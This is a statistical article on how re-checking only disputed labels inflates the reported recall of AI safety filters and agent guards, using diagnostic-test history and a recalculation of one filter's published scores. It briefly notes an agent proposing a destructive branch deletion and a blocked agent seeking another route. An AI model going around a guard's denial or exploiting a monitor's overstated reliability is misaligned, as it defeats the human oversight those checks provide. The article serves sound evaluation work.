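# How ground-truth adjudication can inflate the measured recall of AI safety filters

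## What a miss rate measures and who decides what counts as a miss

A safety filter is a classifier, often a language model, that labels prompts, responses or actions as harmful or harmless so that a developer can block or review the harmful ones. Developers who publish results for a filter usually report its recall, the share of truly harmful items that it flags, or its miss rate, the share that it lets through. Both figures require somebody to decide which items are truly harmful. That decision takes judgement, and developers often revise it after seeing where the filter's output differs from the labels. Medical researchers faced the same problem when they evaluated diagnostic tests, and they developed most of the theory.

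### Safety filters and agent guards

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that takes text or images and returns a flag, along with a score for each of several written harm categories. The "illicit" category covers advice on committing illicit acts, and OpenAI gives "how to shoplift" as an example. A shop that runs a chat assistant could pass every customer message through this model and decline to answer flagged ones, such as a question about how to get a jacket past the door alarm. The shop could also send flagged messages to a human reviewer, or act against accounts that keep submitting them.

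An agent guard is a safety filter for actions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, runs commands on a user's behalf, and in its "auto mode" a classifier checks the riskier kinds of command before they run. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work in a code repository). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The guard is supposed to block that command. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), so the classifier's verdict now often replaces a person's click on "approve", and any dangerous command it misses will run.

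### The two-by-two table

In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 messages, a panel of people reads every message and labels 100 harmful and 900 harmless. The filter then classifies each message.

| | Label: harmful | Label: harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 80 | 45 | 125 |
| Filter lets through | 20 | 855 | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Filter and label agree on 935 messages: 80 agreed positives and 855 agreed negatives. The other 65 are disagreements, made up of 20 apparent misses and 45 apparent false alarms. Four rates follow from the counts:

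- Recall (in medicine, sensitivity) = 80 / 100 = 80%.
- Miss rate = 20 / 100 = 20%, which is one minus recall.
- False-alarm rate = 45 / 900 = 5%. Medical papers usually report its complement, specificity, here 95%.
- Precision = 80 / 125 = 64%, the share of flagged messages that are harmful.

The table allows only two verdicts, but some filters return more. Qwen Guard, a filter from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial". *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) compared 14 filters and counted "controversial" as unsafe, which gave Qwen Guard a recall of 84% and first place. Counting the label as safe would have reduced the filter's recall to 47% and put it in tenth place.

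Recall and miss rate use only the "harmful" column of the table, and the false-alarm rate uses only the "harmless" column. Precision draws on both columns, so it depends on how many harmful items there are for each harmless one. The share of all items that are truly harmful is the prevalence, and the relation is:

precision = (recall × prevalence) / (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

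Prevalence varies widely between test sets and real use. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, 54.7% of the 79,331 items are unsafe. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) put about 6,000 prompts to seven language models and found 3.66% of the resulting exchanges harmful. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.05% of messages in live traffic contain signs of suicidal thinking or intent. If the invented filter kept its 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate at each of these prevalences, 100,000 items would give the following results.

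| Prevalence | Where it comes from | Harmful items flagged | Harmless items flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54.7% | Harsh and colleagues | 43,760 | 2,265 | 95% |
| 10% | Invented test set | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 3.66% | Mishra and colleagues | 2,928 | 4,817 | 38% |
| 0.05% | OpenAI | 40 | about 5,000 | 0.8% |

Published results show the same drop in precision. WildGuard, an openly available filter, had a precision of 73% and a recall of 74% in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 33%. In the test set that Mishra and colleagues used, 3.56% of exchanges were harmful. At that prevalence, the same recall and false-alarm rate would yield a precision of about 8%. Mishra and colleagues measured 6% when they ran WildGuard on the prompts alone. The two figures are close partly by luck, because the labels describe the model's response and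 WildGuard saw only the prompt, but prevalence clearly accounts for most of the drop.

### A reference standard that can itself be wrong

Medical researchers fill in the same table when they evaluate a new diagnostic test, with the test in place of the filter and a reference standard in place of the panel. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing whether a patient has the condition. The standard may be a single test or a combination of methods, but it must not take the new test's result into account.

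The best available method can still err. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes a study that scored chest CT scans for COVID-19 against a single PCR test. The scans had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of only 25%. But PCR misses some early infections. When an infected patient had a negative PCR and a positive scan, the study counted the scan as a false positive. When both methods missed an infection, it counted the scan as a true negative and left the patient out of the total number infected. The study's researchers acknowledged that they might have overestimated sensitivity and underestimated specificity.

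Errors in the standard can also push the figures the other way. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* warns of both over- and underestimates, and Pavlou and colleagues explain that the direction depends on whether the two methods tend to err on the same patients. If the standard's errors are unrelated to those of the new test, the standard will label some healthy patients sick, the new test will correctly call most of them healthy, and each of those correct results will count as a miss. If both methods fail on the same patients, the new test will look better than it is.

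When the comparison method does not qualify as a reference standard, FDA says the maker should not use the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" and should instead report "positive percent agreement" and "negative percent agreement." The arithmetic is identical, but the different names make it clearer that two methods can agree and both be wrong. AI developers have no such convention, and they report recall against whatever labels a dataset came with.

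### Three decisions that come before the statistics

Someone has to decide which items get a reference label, who or what assigns it, and which labels to recheck. Each of these choices can change a miss rate more than a real improvement in the filter would.

The choice of test items determines which harmful cases a filter can miss. Harsh and colleagues tested Qwen Guard on items from two sets of harmful requests for language models, and it flagged all 103 from HarmBench but only 55% of the 154 from StrongREJECT. Recall pooled across sources therefore depends on the share of items taken from each. Anthropic tested its agent guard on 52 real dangerous actions, all from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed. Selection is most clearly a problem when evaluators check only what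 the filter flagged (partial verification), because most misses then go uncounted. *Verification bias*, from Catalog of Bias, cites a meta-analysis of stool blood tests for bowel cancer in which pooled sensitivity was 0.70 in studies with this kind of flaw and 0.36 in studies without it.

The number of items counted as harmful depends on who labels them, and labellers differ a good deal. Mishra and colleagues had two people and a language model label the same 1,050 exchanges. One person marked 161 as harmful, the other 103, and the model 163. The two people gave the same label to 92.6% of the exchanges, but most of these were obviously harmless. These figures imply that both people marked the same 93 exchanges as harmful. A filter that copied the second person's labels exactly would therefore have a recall of 93 / 161, or 58%, when scored against the first person's labels. A filter that copied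 the first person's labels would have a recall of 93 / 103, or 90%, when scored against the second person's.

Experts also disagree about labels. When OpenAI had clinicians rate model responses about mental health, emotional reliance and suicide, they agreed 71% to 77% of the time. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) asked people to relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, a widely used safety dataset, and the new labels matched the old ones for 72%. The researchers had picked prompts on which a classifier was unsure, so agreement across the whole dataset is probably higher, but a filter's misses tend to be among such prompts.

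Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, trace such disagreement to misreadings of the task, vague policy wording and differing values. Misreading the task is easy because someone has to choose what is labelled, such as the prompt alone or the whole exchange. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, a user asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. The prompt is harmful, but the exchange as a whole is safe if the model refuses. Across their 41,944 exchanges, the prompt and response labels agreed only 50.5% of the time. Part of that mismatch comes from source datasets that used "malicious" to mean an attempt to hijack the model's instructions, whether or not the request was otherwise harmful.

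Even with a fixed labelling method, someone has to set the cut-off between harmful and harmless. Most items in the benchmark of Harsh and colleagues carry a toxicity score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted scores above 0.5 as unsafe. When they moved the cut-off to 0.3, Qwen Guard's recall fell from 84% to 71%, and at 0.7 it rose to 92%, though the filter's verdicts did not change. A high cut-off counts only the blatant cases as harmful, and those are easier to catch. A labeller is a poor choice if it applies a different policy from the one the filter is meant to enforce, or if it shares the filter's blind spots and so labels the filter's misses harmless.

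Adjudication means deciding an item's label again after it has already been labelled. There are good reasons to do this, since labels this unstable surely contain mistakes. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports rechecking 1,420 of the apparent failures on its benchmark and judging 77% of the apparent misses to be wrong labels, compared with 3% of the apparent false alarms. *GLiGuard* (2026) contains a similar review of another filter's apparent errors and also attributes a substantial share of them to questionable labels. Adjudication goes wrong when it covers only items on which the filter and the label disagree (disagreement-only adjudication), because every changed label then favours the filter.

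### Why recall is the fragile figure

Harsh and colleagues rank their 14 filters by recall because, they argue, a missed harmful item does more damage than a false alarm. Recall is also harder to measure than the false-alarm rate, partly because harmful items are rare and the denominator is small. In an FDA example with 220 patients, 51 have the condition. The new test detects 44 of the 51, a sensitivity, or recall, of 86.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 74.3% to 93.2%. It also clears 168 of the 169 healthy patients, and the interval for that rate is narrower, from 96.7% to 99.9%. A larger sample would narrow both intervals but would not correct wrong labels.

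False alarms also tend to be easier to notice than misses. A customer whose innocent question is refused can complain. When Claude Code's guard blocks a command, the agent receives the denial with a reason and usually looks for another route. After three denials in a row, the system turns to the user. A miss triggers no such response, so the missed item looks like everything else the filter let through unless somebody goes looking or the harm comes to light later.

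If the panel overlooked 17 harmful messages among the 855 agreed negatives (2%) in the invented test set, the true number of harmful messages is 117, and recall drops from 80% to 80 / 117, or 68%. The false-alarm rate rises only from 5.0% to 5.1%, and precision stays at 64%.

The effect grows as prevalence falls. Suppose the labels mark 50 of 100,000 messages as harmful, the proportion in OpenAI's estimate, and the filter catches 40 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the filter and the labels agree that about 95,000 messages are harmless. If one in a thousand of those is actually harmful, the filter has missed 95 more messages than the table shows, and its recall is 40 / 145, or 28%, instead of the 80% the developer would report. Reviewers who start from the disagreements between filter and label would never see those 95 messages.

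## Why re-checking only the disagreements raises recall

Suppose the developer of the invented filter sends the 65 disputed messages to a second panel and leaves the other 935 alone. This is a natural use of reviewers' time, since labelling mistakes are probably more common where the filter and the first panel disagreed. But recall can then only rise or stay the same, however well the second panel does its work. Microbiologists call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They used it for more than a decade before criticism of it appeared, and in the dispute that followed, researchers worked out its arithmetic in detail.

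### Corrections that can only help the filter

The score stays the same if the second panel upholds the first label on a disputed message. Since there are only two possible labels, overturning the first one means agreeing with the filter, which changes an apparent error into a correct result. Re-checking disputed messages therefore cannot turn a correct result into an error.

For the algebra, let TP stand for the agreed positives (80 in the invented test set), FN for the apparent misses (20), FP for the apparent false alarms (45) and TN for the agreed negatives (855). The adjudicator relabels a share f of the apparent misses as harmless and a share g of the apparent false alarms as harmful. Recall, originally TP / (TP + FN), becomes:

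adjudicated recall = (TP + g·FP) / (TP + g·FP + (1 − f)·FN)

Recall depends only on the ratio of caught harmful items to missed ones, which starts at TP / FN, or 4 to 1 here. Adjudication changes this ratio to (TP + g·FP) / ((1 − f)·FN). Since f and g lie between 0 and 1, the numerator cannot shrink and the denominator cannot grow, so recall cannot fall. It stays the same only if the adjudicator changes no labels.

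Re-checking only the disagreements also never lowers specificity, the share of harmless items that the filter lets through. Specificity changes from TN / (TN + FP) to (TN + f·FN) / (TN + f·FN + (1 − g)·FP). Alonzo and Pepe (1998), in *Assessing the Accuracy of a New Diagnostic Test*, reach the same result for medical tests and extend it to precision and to negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct.

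None of this depends on who the adjudicator is. Four adjudicators of very different quality would give the invented filter these results:

| Adjudicator | Apparent misses relabelled harmless | Apparent false alarms relabelled harmful | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 20 | 0 of 45 | 80.0% | 5.0% |
| A careful panel | 10 of 20 | 9 of 45 | 89.9% | 4.0% |
| A coin | 10 of 20 | 22 of 45 | 91.1% | 2.6% |
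| A copy of the filter | 20 of 20 | 45 of 45 | 100% | 0% |

The filter scores better with the coin than with the careful panel. Hiding the filter's verdicts from the reviewers is still worthwhile, because it removes the temptation to side with the filter and so may keep f and g no higher than the messages justify. Even then, re-checking cannot lower recall, because that would require f or g to be negative.

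Clearing one apparent miss raises the invented filter's recall by about 0.8 percentage points, while confirming one apparent false alarm as harmful raises it by about 0.2. For small changes, the ratio between these effects equals TP / FN, so it grows as the filter improves. At a recall of 95%, clearing one apparent miss raises recall about as much as confirming 19 apparent false alarms as harmful. A developer with a good filter can therefore greatly reduce its reported miss rate by overturning a few labels. If the careful panel had reviewed only the apparent misses, it would have raised the invented filter's recall to 80 / 90, or 88.9%.

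### The labels nobody rechecked

If the first panel mislabeled 10 harmless messages as harmful, removing those 10 from the filter's misses is a valid correction, even though it raises recall. But the panel probably also made mistakes among the other 935 messages, where it agreed with the filter, and all of those mistakes make the filter look better than it is. A harmless message that both labeled harmful counts as a catch, while a harmful message that both labeled harmless counts as a correct pass and is left out of the recall calculation.

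Let u be the share of agreed positives that are really harmless, and v the share of agreed negatives that are really harmful. If the adjudicator was right about every disputed item, then:

true recall = ((1 − u)·TP + g·FP) / ((1 − u)·TP + g·FP + (1 − f)·FN + v·TN)

Correcting the adjudicated figure for u removes catches, and correcting it for v adds misses. Both corrections lower recall, so even a perfect adjudicator who sees all the disagreements, but only those, will produce a figure that is either exact or too high. The size of the error depends mostly on v. In the invented test set, a u of 5% would remove 4 catches and lower recall from 89.9% to 89.5%. A v of 5% would instead add 43 misses and lower recall to 62.7%.

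| Harmful messages among the 855 agreed negatives | True recall (u = 0) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 89.9% |
| 5 (0.6%) | 85.6% |
| 12 (1.4%) | 80.2% |
| 17 (2.0%) | 76.7% |
| 43 (5.0%) | 62.7% |

Somewhere between 12 and 13 hidden messages, the whole gain from adjudication disappears and true recall is back at the original 80%. Setting true recall equal to TP / (TP + FN) and solving for v gives the break-even value:

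v* = (FN / TN) × (f − u + g·FP / TP)

With f = 0.5, g = 0.2 and u = 0, v* is 1.43%, or 12.25 of the 855 messages. If v is larger than this, the unadjudicated recall of 80% was already too high, and adjudication moved it further from the true value.

Multiplying both sides by TN shows why a tiny v can matter. The number of hidden harmful items that cancels the gain is FN × (f − u + g·FP / TP), which does not depend on TN. If the test set had ten times as many agreed negatives and the same counts elsewhere, about 12 hidden harmful messages would still cancel the gain. They would make up only 0.14% of the agreed negatives, and few labelling processes have an error rate that low.

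The earlier example of live traffic had 50 harmful labels among 100,000 messages, with 40 of the 50 caught, about 5,000 apparent false alarms and 95,000 agreed negatives. Suppose an adjudicator finds that 5 of the 10 apparent misses were harmless and that 1% of the apparent false alarms, 50 messages, were harmful. Recall rises from 80% to 90 / 95, or 94.7%. But if 18 of the 95,000 agreed negatives were harmful, about one in 5,300, true recall would be slightly below 80%. If one in a thousand were harmful, it would be 90 / 190, or 47%, half the adjudicated figure. Lipman and Astles (1998), in *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis*, similarly concluded that the size of the bias in laboratory tests depends partly on the share of abnormal specimens, and that sensitivity (recall) is among the estimates most affected when that share is low.

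### Chlamydia tests scored against cell culture

*Chlamydia trachomatis* is the most common bacterial cause of sexually transmitted infection. For years the reference standard for detecting it was cell culture, in which a laboratory tries to grow the bacterium from a patient's specimen. Culture almost never produces a false positive, but it misses some infections. In the 1990s manufacturers introduced tests that copy a stretch of the bacterium's DNA until there is enough to detect. These DNA-amplification tests could find infections that culture missed, but a study that used culture as the ground truth counted these detections as false positives.

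Laboratories responded by running a third test on the disputed specimens. If the result was positive, they reclassified the patient as infected and recalculated sensitivity and specificity. Some studies retested only the specimens that were positive on the new test and negative on culture, while others also retested those with the opposite results. Alonzo and Pepe trace the practice to at least 1984 and cite its use with tests for gonorrhoea, tuberculosis, hepatitis C and herpes, among others.

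The first published concerns that Alonzo and Pepe cite date from 1996. Hadgu (1996) argued in a two-page Lancet article, *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, that the method biases sensitivity and specificity upwards even when the third test is perfect, and that nobody should use it to evaluate a diagnostic test. Alonzo and Pepe also object in principle that sensitivity is supposed to compare a test with an independent standard, but under discrepant analysis the new test's own result helps decide which specimens get a third test, and therefore who counts as infected. This makes it unclear what the resulting percentage measures.

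They illustrate the effect with real specimens from 324 men and women at two clinics in China and Taiwan, which Wu and colleagues had collected for a study published in 1991. The test being evaluated was an enzyme immunoassay, which detects the bacterium's antigens (substances that antibodies bind to) instead of its DNA. Culture was the reference, and PCR, which amplifies DNA, was the third test.

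| | Culture positive | Culture negative |
|---|---|---|
| Immunoassay positive | 20 | 7 |
| Immunoassay negative | 3 | 294 |

The immunoassay's sensitivity was 20 / 23, or 87.0%, when measured against culture alone. PCR found infection in 4 of the 7 apparent false positives and ruled it out in 1 of the 3 apparent misses, so discrepant analysis raised sensitivity to 24 / 26, or 92.3%. This study also had PCR results for the specimens on which the two tests agreed, which normally aren't retested. PCR was positive for 2 of the 294 agreed negatives.

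With f = 1/3, g = 4/7 and u = 0, the break-even formula gives 1.6 specimens, so the two infections that PCR found are enough to cancel the gain. If the PCR results were correct for all the culture-negative specimens and for the three apparent misses, sensitivity was 24 / 28, or 85.7%. Alonzo and Pepe calculate 24 / 29, or 82.8%, because they count a patient as infected if either culture or PCR is positive, so the apparent miss that was PCR-negative still counts as a miss.

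Because only 23 patients were culture-positive, the 95% confidence interval around the original 87.0% is wide, from about 68% to 95%, and includes all of these estimates. The study is therefore better evidence of how the correction works than of its usual size. Alonzo and Pepe also calculated the effect of more hidden infections. If PCR had found 9 among the 294 agreed negatives (about 3%), sensitivity would have dropped to 66.7%. Specificity would have dropped only from 99% to 98% even if half of the agreed negatives had been infected.

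### When the adjudicated figure is closer to the truth

Defenders of discrepant analysis rightly argued that the unadjusted figures were also wrong, because culture missed infections and a test that found them deserved credit. A faulty reference can severely understate a test's sensitivity. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, cite a hypothetical case in which a test with a true sensitivity of 98% appears to detect only 67.1% of infections. They conclude that discrepant analysis always produces higher figures than the raw comparison, but that either figure may be closer to the truth, depending on how the reference's errors are distributed over the four cells of the table.

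Green, Black and Johnson (1998), in *Evaluation of bias in diagnostic-test sensitivity and specificity estimates*, modelled this for DNA-amplification tests scored against chlamydia culture. In the version they considered, laboratories retest only specimens that are positive on the new test and negative on culture. The method's specificity estimate had a small bias, generally smaller than that of the culture-based estimate. How well the method estimated sensitivity depended critically on whether culture's specificity was exactly 100% or slightly less.

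A hypothetical group of 10,000 patients shows why such a small difference matters. Of these patients, 500 are infected, and culture finds 400 of them. The new test detects 90% of infections, whether or not culture found them, and never flags a healthy patient. The third test is perfect. If culture never reports a false infection, the raw sensitivity is 360 / 400, or 90%, which is correct. Retesting adds the 90 infections that the new test found and culture missed, but not the 10 that both missed, giving 450 / 490, or 91.8%. If culture instead wrongly reports infection in 1% of the 9,500 healthy patients, the new test correctly clears all 95 of those patients, but the raw sensitivity counts each as a miss.

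| Situation | Raw sensitivity | After retesting only new-test positives | After retesting all disagreements | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Culture has no false positives | 90.0% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Culture has 1% false positives | 72.7% | 76.9% | 91.8% | 90.0% |
| Culture has no false positives, but the new test finds only half of the infections that culture missed | 90.0% | 91.1% | 91.1% | 82.0% |

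When culture has false positives, the raw estimate is far too low. Retesting only the new test's positives barely helps, while retesting all the disagreements brings the estimate within two points of the truth. This is the best case for adjudication, and it also applies to safety filters. If a dataset labels many harmless prompts as harmful, raw recall will understate the filter's true recall. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes such a dataset and attributes most of the apparent misses to wrong labels.

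In the bottom row of the table, the new test tends to fail on the same patients as culture, perhaps because their specimens contain very few bacteria. Raw sensitivity is then already too high, and adjudication raises it further. Alonzo and Pepe show that when the reference has no false positives, true sensitivity is a weighted average of the new test's detection rate among infections the reference found and its detection rate among those the reference missed. Raw sensitivity is only the first of these rates, so it is too high whenever the second is lower. In the Chinese and Taiwanese specimens, the immunoassay detected 20 of the 23 infections that culture reported but only 4 of the 6 that culture missed and PCR found.

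Safety filters probably resemble the bottom row in this respect. Harmful messages that a human panel overlooks tend to be indirect or disguised, and there is little reason to expect a filter to find those as easily as blatant ones. How much this offsets the benefit of clearing false "harmful" labels will vary by dataset.

If a perfect adjudicator reviews every disagreement, the adjudicated recall is never below the true recall. It is therefore closer to the truth than the raw figure exactly when true recall lies above the midpoint between the raw and adjudicated figures. For the invented filter, that midpoint is 84.9%. If the 855 agreed negatives include at most 5 harmful messages, the adjudicated figure of 89.9% is closer. If they include 6 to 12, the raw figure of 80% is closer, though slightly too low. If they include 13 or more, both figures are too high, and the adjudicated figure is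 further off.

Hawkins and colleagues give a favourable example with 3,000 hypothetical specimens, on which the test's raw sensitivity is 90%. They suppose that a perfect third test examines 200 specimens from each of the four cells.

| Cell | Specimens | Share truly infected |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed positives | 1,800 | 95% |
| Apparent false positives | 600 | 40% |
| Apparent misses | 200 | 15% |
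| Agreed negatives | 400 | 15% |

True sensitivity is 95.6%. Correcting only the disagreements would give 2,040 / 2,070, or 98.6%, which is 3 points too high, while the raw figure is 5.6 points too low. Adjudication gives the closer estimate here even though 15% of the agreed negatives are infected. This is mainly because most of the apparent misses were mistakes in the reference, and because the agreed negatives are so few that 15% of them is only 60 patients. About two-thirds of the specimens in this example are infected, which is not far from a benchmark in which half the items are harmful. In live traffic, almost everything is an agreed negative, so the same rate of overlooked harm would far outweigh the correction.

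All these calculations assume that the third test is correct. According to Alonzo and Pepe, modelling by Green and colleagues showed that an imperfect third test can produce even larger biases, and the greatest concern is a third test whose errors resemble those of the test under evaluation. In the invented test set, 10 of the 20 apparent misses were truly harmless. A second panel that tended to make the same errors as the filter might clear 18 of the 20. Recall would then reach 89 / 91, or 98%, without any re-check of the agreed negatives.

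### Patient infection status

Chlamydia researchers later adopted a different reference, partly to avoid these problems. *Evaluation of the performance of nucleic acid amplification tests (NAATs)* (Rönn, Mc Grath-Lone and colleagues, 2019) describes it as an extended gold standard that pools information from several tests or several sites in the body. In the simplest version of this patient-infected-status algorithm, a laboratory applies four combinations of test and specimen to every patient, such as two different tests on both a swab and a urine sample. It classifies a patient as infected if two or more results are positive, and as uninfected otherwise, then scores the new test against that classification. Because every patient goes through the same procedure, it should in principle be as likely to identify an infection that the new test misses as one that it finds.

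*Evaluation of screening tests for detecting Chlamydia trachomatis* (2012) tested the algorithm by simulation, so the researchers knew the true values and could compare the estimates with them. In a series of scenarios, none of the algorithm's 95% confidence intervals for sensitivity or prevalence contained the true value, when about 19 out of 20 should. The estimates of sensitivity and specificity also shifted markedly when the researchers changed the true prevalence, although a test's accuracy need not depend on how many patients are infected. By then, manufacturers had already put figures from the algorithm into FDA-approved package inserts. The researchers recommended no longer using the algorithm to estimate sensitivity and specificity.

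Prevalence can have this effect through false positives in the reference, among other ways. Suppose the algorithm finds every infected patient but also wrongly classes 0.5% of healthy patients as infected, and a new test with a true sensitivity of 95% clears all of those healthy patients. Among 10,000 patients with a prevalence of 20%, the algorithm classes 2,040 as infected and the new test detects 1,900 of them, an apparent sensitivity of 93%. At a prevalence of 2%, the algorithm classes 249 as infected and the new test detects 190, or 76%. The test is the same in both groups, but false positives make up 2% of the algorithm's infected count in the first group and 20% in the second.

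Rönn and colleagues point out that patient infection status shares another weakness with discrepant analysis, because the verdict is often not independent of the test under evaluation. They reviewed nine studies that compared vaginal swabs with cervical or urine specimens. In eight, they rated the risk of bias in the definition of infection as high because the researchers had defined the algorithm unclearly, had used the vaginal swabs to help decide the verdict against which those same swabs were scored, or both. The studies also differed in how many positive results they required to classify a patient as infected, and the reviewers judged that they could not sensibly pool the results. Six of the nine studies combined patient infection status with discrepant analysis by running extra tests on discordant results.

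Discrepant analysis is also still used on its own. *Clinical Performance of the Xpert® CT/NG Test*, a 2022 evaluation in Chinese hospitals, compared a rapid test for chlamydia and gonorrhoea with an established one and settled the disagreements by DNA sequencing. For chlamydia in urine, sequencing supported the new test on 3 of 11 disputed specimens. The recalculated sensitivity was 100%, so the review upheld none of the apparent misses and counted the other 8 disagreements as false alarms. An infection that both tests missed could not have lowered that figure. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, a study of a test for infections in joint fluid, also investigated disagreements with additional tests where enough of the specimen remained. It reported the results but left the original sensitivity and specificity figures unchanged.

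## Two AI safety evaluations recalculated

Developers of AI safety filters now publish the same kind of correction that the chlamydia laboratories made. Two reports from summer 2026 contain enough numbers to check its effect. In the first, a company reviewed its own filter's failures against its own written policy, and the reported miss rate fell by two thirds. In the second, reviewers who could not see the earlier verdicts relabelled 84 disputed items, and the miss rate fell by about a sixth.

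### HaloGuard 1.0 and its "de-noised" scores

HaloGuard 1.0 is a pair of prompt filters, with 0.8 billion and 4 billion parameters, that the company Astroware AI released for anyone to download and run. Astroware first wrote a policy, which it calls a constitution, with 2,940 narrow subcategories of harmful and harmless requests, then generated the training examples from it.

The headline scores in *HaloGuard 1.0* use the original labels of seven public benchmarks. On those labels, the smaller filter has a miss rate of 9.5%, a false-alarm rate of 4.3% and an average F1 of 90.9. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both precision and recall are high. The best of the eight rival filters had an average F1 of 87.0. Astroware scored the rivals on the original labels too, so its claim to lead the field does not depend on adjudication.

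Astroware rechecked 1,420 failures from two consecutive rounds of English-language testing by comparing each one with the constitution. It judged 731 to be benchmark mislabels, 648 to be genuine errors by the filter and 41 to be too ambiguous to settle. The mislabel rates were 77% for apparent misses and 3% for apparent false alarms. These rates imply that there were about 930 misses and 490 false alarms, and that Astroware overturned roughly 716 labels among the misses and 15 among the false alarms.

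Astroware then recalculated the scores with the overturned labels corrected and called the results "de-noised":

| Filter | Labels | F1 | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | Original | 90.9 | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| 0.8 billion parameters | De-noised | 95.3 | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | Original | 92.1 | 3.5% | 9.6% |
| 4 billion parameters | De-noised | 95.9 | 2.6% | 3.4% |

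Astroware deserves credit for printing both sets of scores side by side and leading with the less flattering one. It also counted ambiguous cases as failures, along with every failure that nobody had reviewed (26% of the misses and 37% of the false alarms in the later round). For these reasons it describes the de-noised figures as a conservative lower bound on performance. That is a fair description of how it treated the disputed prompts, but it does not hold for the filter as a whole, because the review left out every prompt on which the filter and the benchmark agreed.

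The paper omits most of what a reader would need to trust the 77%. It does not report who the adjudicators were, how many there were, or whether they were people or a language model. It also does not report whether they knew what the filter had decided, or how often they agreed with each other. It mentions no review of the prompts that the filter got right or of the rivals' failures.

Because of the last omission, HaloGuard's de-noised F1 of 95.3 should not be compared with the rivals' 87.0, which was not de-noised. If "Write a plan for world domination" is a harmless joke that a benchmark wrongly labels harmful, every filter that lets it through is wrongly marked as missing a harmful prompt. Rescoring the rivals on Astroware's corrected labels would also be unfair, because Astroware corrected labels only where HaloGuard had failed. A rival that failed on other mislabelled prompts would still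 be marked wrong on them.

### Wrong labels or a different policy

Most readers would probably agree with Astroware on the examples it prints. These include requests for 20 paraphrases of "I hate you", a joke about men, and a stand-up routine about women, all of which the benchmarks label harmful. A request in Spanish asking how to "stalk" a photo on Facebook is less clear. Astroware relabelled it safe because looking at public photos is legal, but a company with a stricter privacy policy could reasonably keep the harmful label.

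An adjudicator who overturns 77% of "harmful" labels and 3% of "harmless" ones is probably applying a narrower definition of harm than the benchmark labellers did. Carelessness alone would have produced errors in both directions. Astroware similarly thinks the labellers leaned towards "harmful" in borderline cases. The narrower definition is the right one for a customer who wants to enforce Astroware's constitution. But Astroware also built the filter's training data from that constitution, so the adjudication partly tests whether the filter learned the rules it was trained on, which is a form of incorporation bias.

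A narrower definition should also apply to the prompts that the filter caught. If the benchmarks over-label harmless prompts as harmful, HaloGuard must have flagged some of those prompts, and under the constitution these catches would be false alarms. Take a hypothetical benchmark with 1,000 prompts labelled harmful and 1,000 labelled harmless, on which the smaller filter performs at its published rates:

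| | Label: harmful | Label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Filter flags | 905 | 43 |
| Filter lets through | 95 | 957 |

If 5% of the 905 agreed positives were harmless under the constitution, the filter would have 45 more false alarms on top of the 43 in the table. The reported drop in the miss rate requires moving about 66 cleared misses into the harmless column, which would bring that column to 1,111 prompts. The false-alarm rate would then be 88 / 1,111, or 7.9%, instead of the reported 3.2%. The miss rate would hardly change.

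### Checking the HaloGuard arithmetic

The published percentages do not quite reproduce the published result. In the hypothetical benchmark, 74% of the 95 apparent misses is about 70 reviewed prompts. If 77% of these are mislabels, removing those 54 leaves 41 misses and a miss rate of 41 / 946, or 4.3%. The reported rate of 3.1% would require removing 66 misses, or 94% of those reviewed. Part of the gap may arise because the 77% covers two rounds of testing, while the 74% covers only one. The rates may also be averages over the seven benchmarks, as the F1 score is, and removing a few misses from a small benchmark can change such an average substantially.

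The fall in the false-alarm rate is harder to explain. Astroware attributes the drop from 4.3% to 3.2% almost entirely to cleared misses joining the pool of harmless prompts, with the number of false alarms nearly unchanged. In a single pool of prompts, the number of harmless prompts would have to grow by about a third. That would require more than three harmful prompts for each harmless one, even if Astroware had cleared every miss. In the balanced example, adding 66 prompts lowers the rate only to 4.0%. Nobody outside the company can tell where the difference comes from without the counts of catches, misses and false alarms for each benchmark.

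The larger filter's original error rates are also uncertain. The table of corrected scores lists an original miss rate of 9.6% and a false-alarm rate of 3.5%. A summary table elsewhere in the paper lists 7.7% and 4.7%, and a passage comparing languages uses 2.3% and 2.4% as the English reference. The larger filter misses about as much as the smaller one according to the first set of figures, but noticeably less according to the second.

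Even if the 3.1% is right for the disputed prompts, overlooked harmful prompts among the agreed negatives could undo the correction. When an adjudicator confirms almost none of the false alarms, the break-even formula reduces to one overlooked harmful prompt for each cleared miss. In the hypothetical benchmark, that means 66 of the 957 agreed negatives.

| Harmful prompts among the 957 agreed negatives | Miss rate after correction for them |
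|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% |
| 10 (1.0%) | 4.1% |
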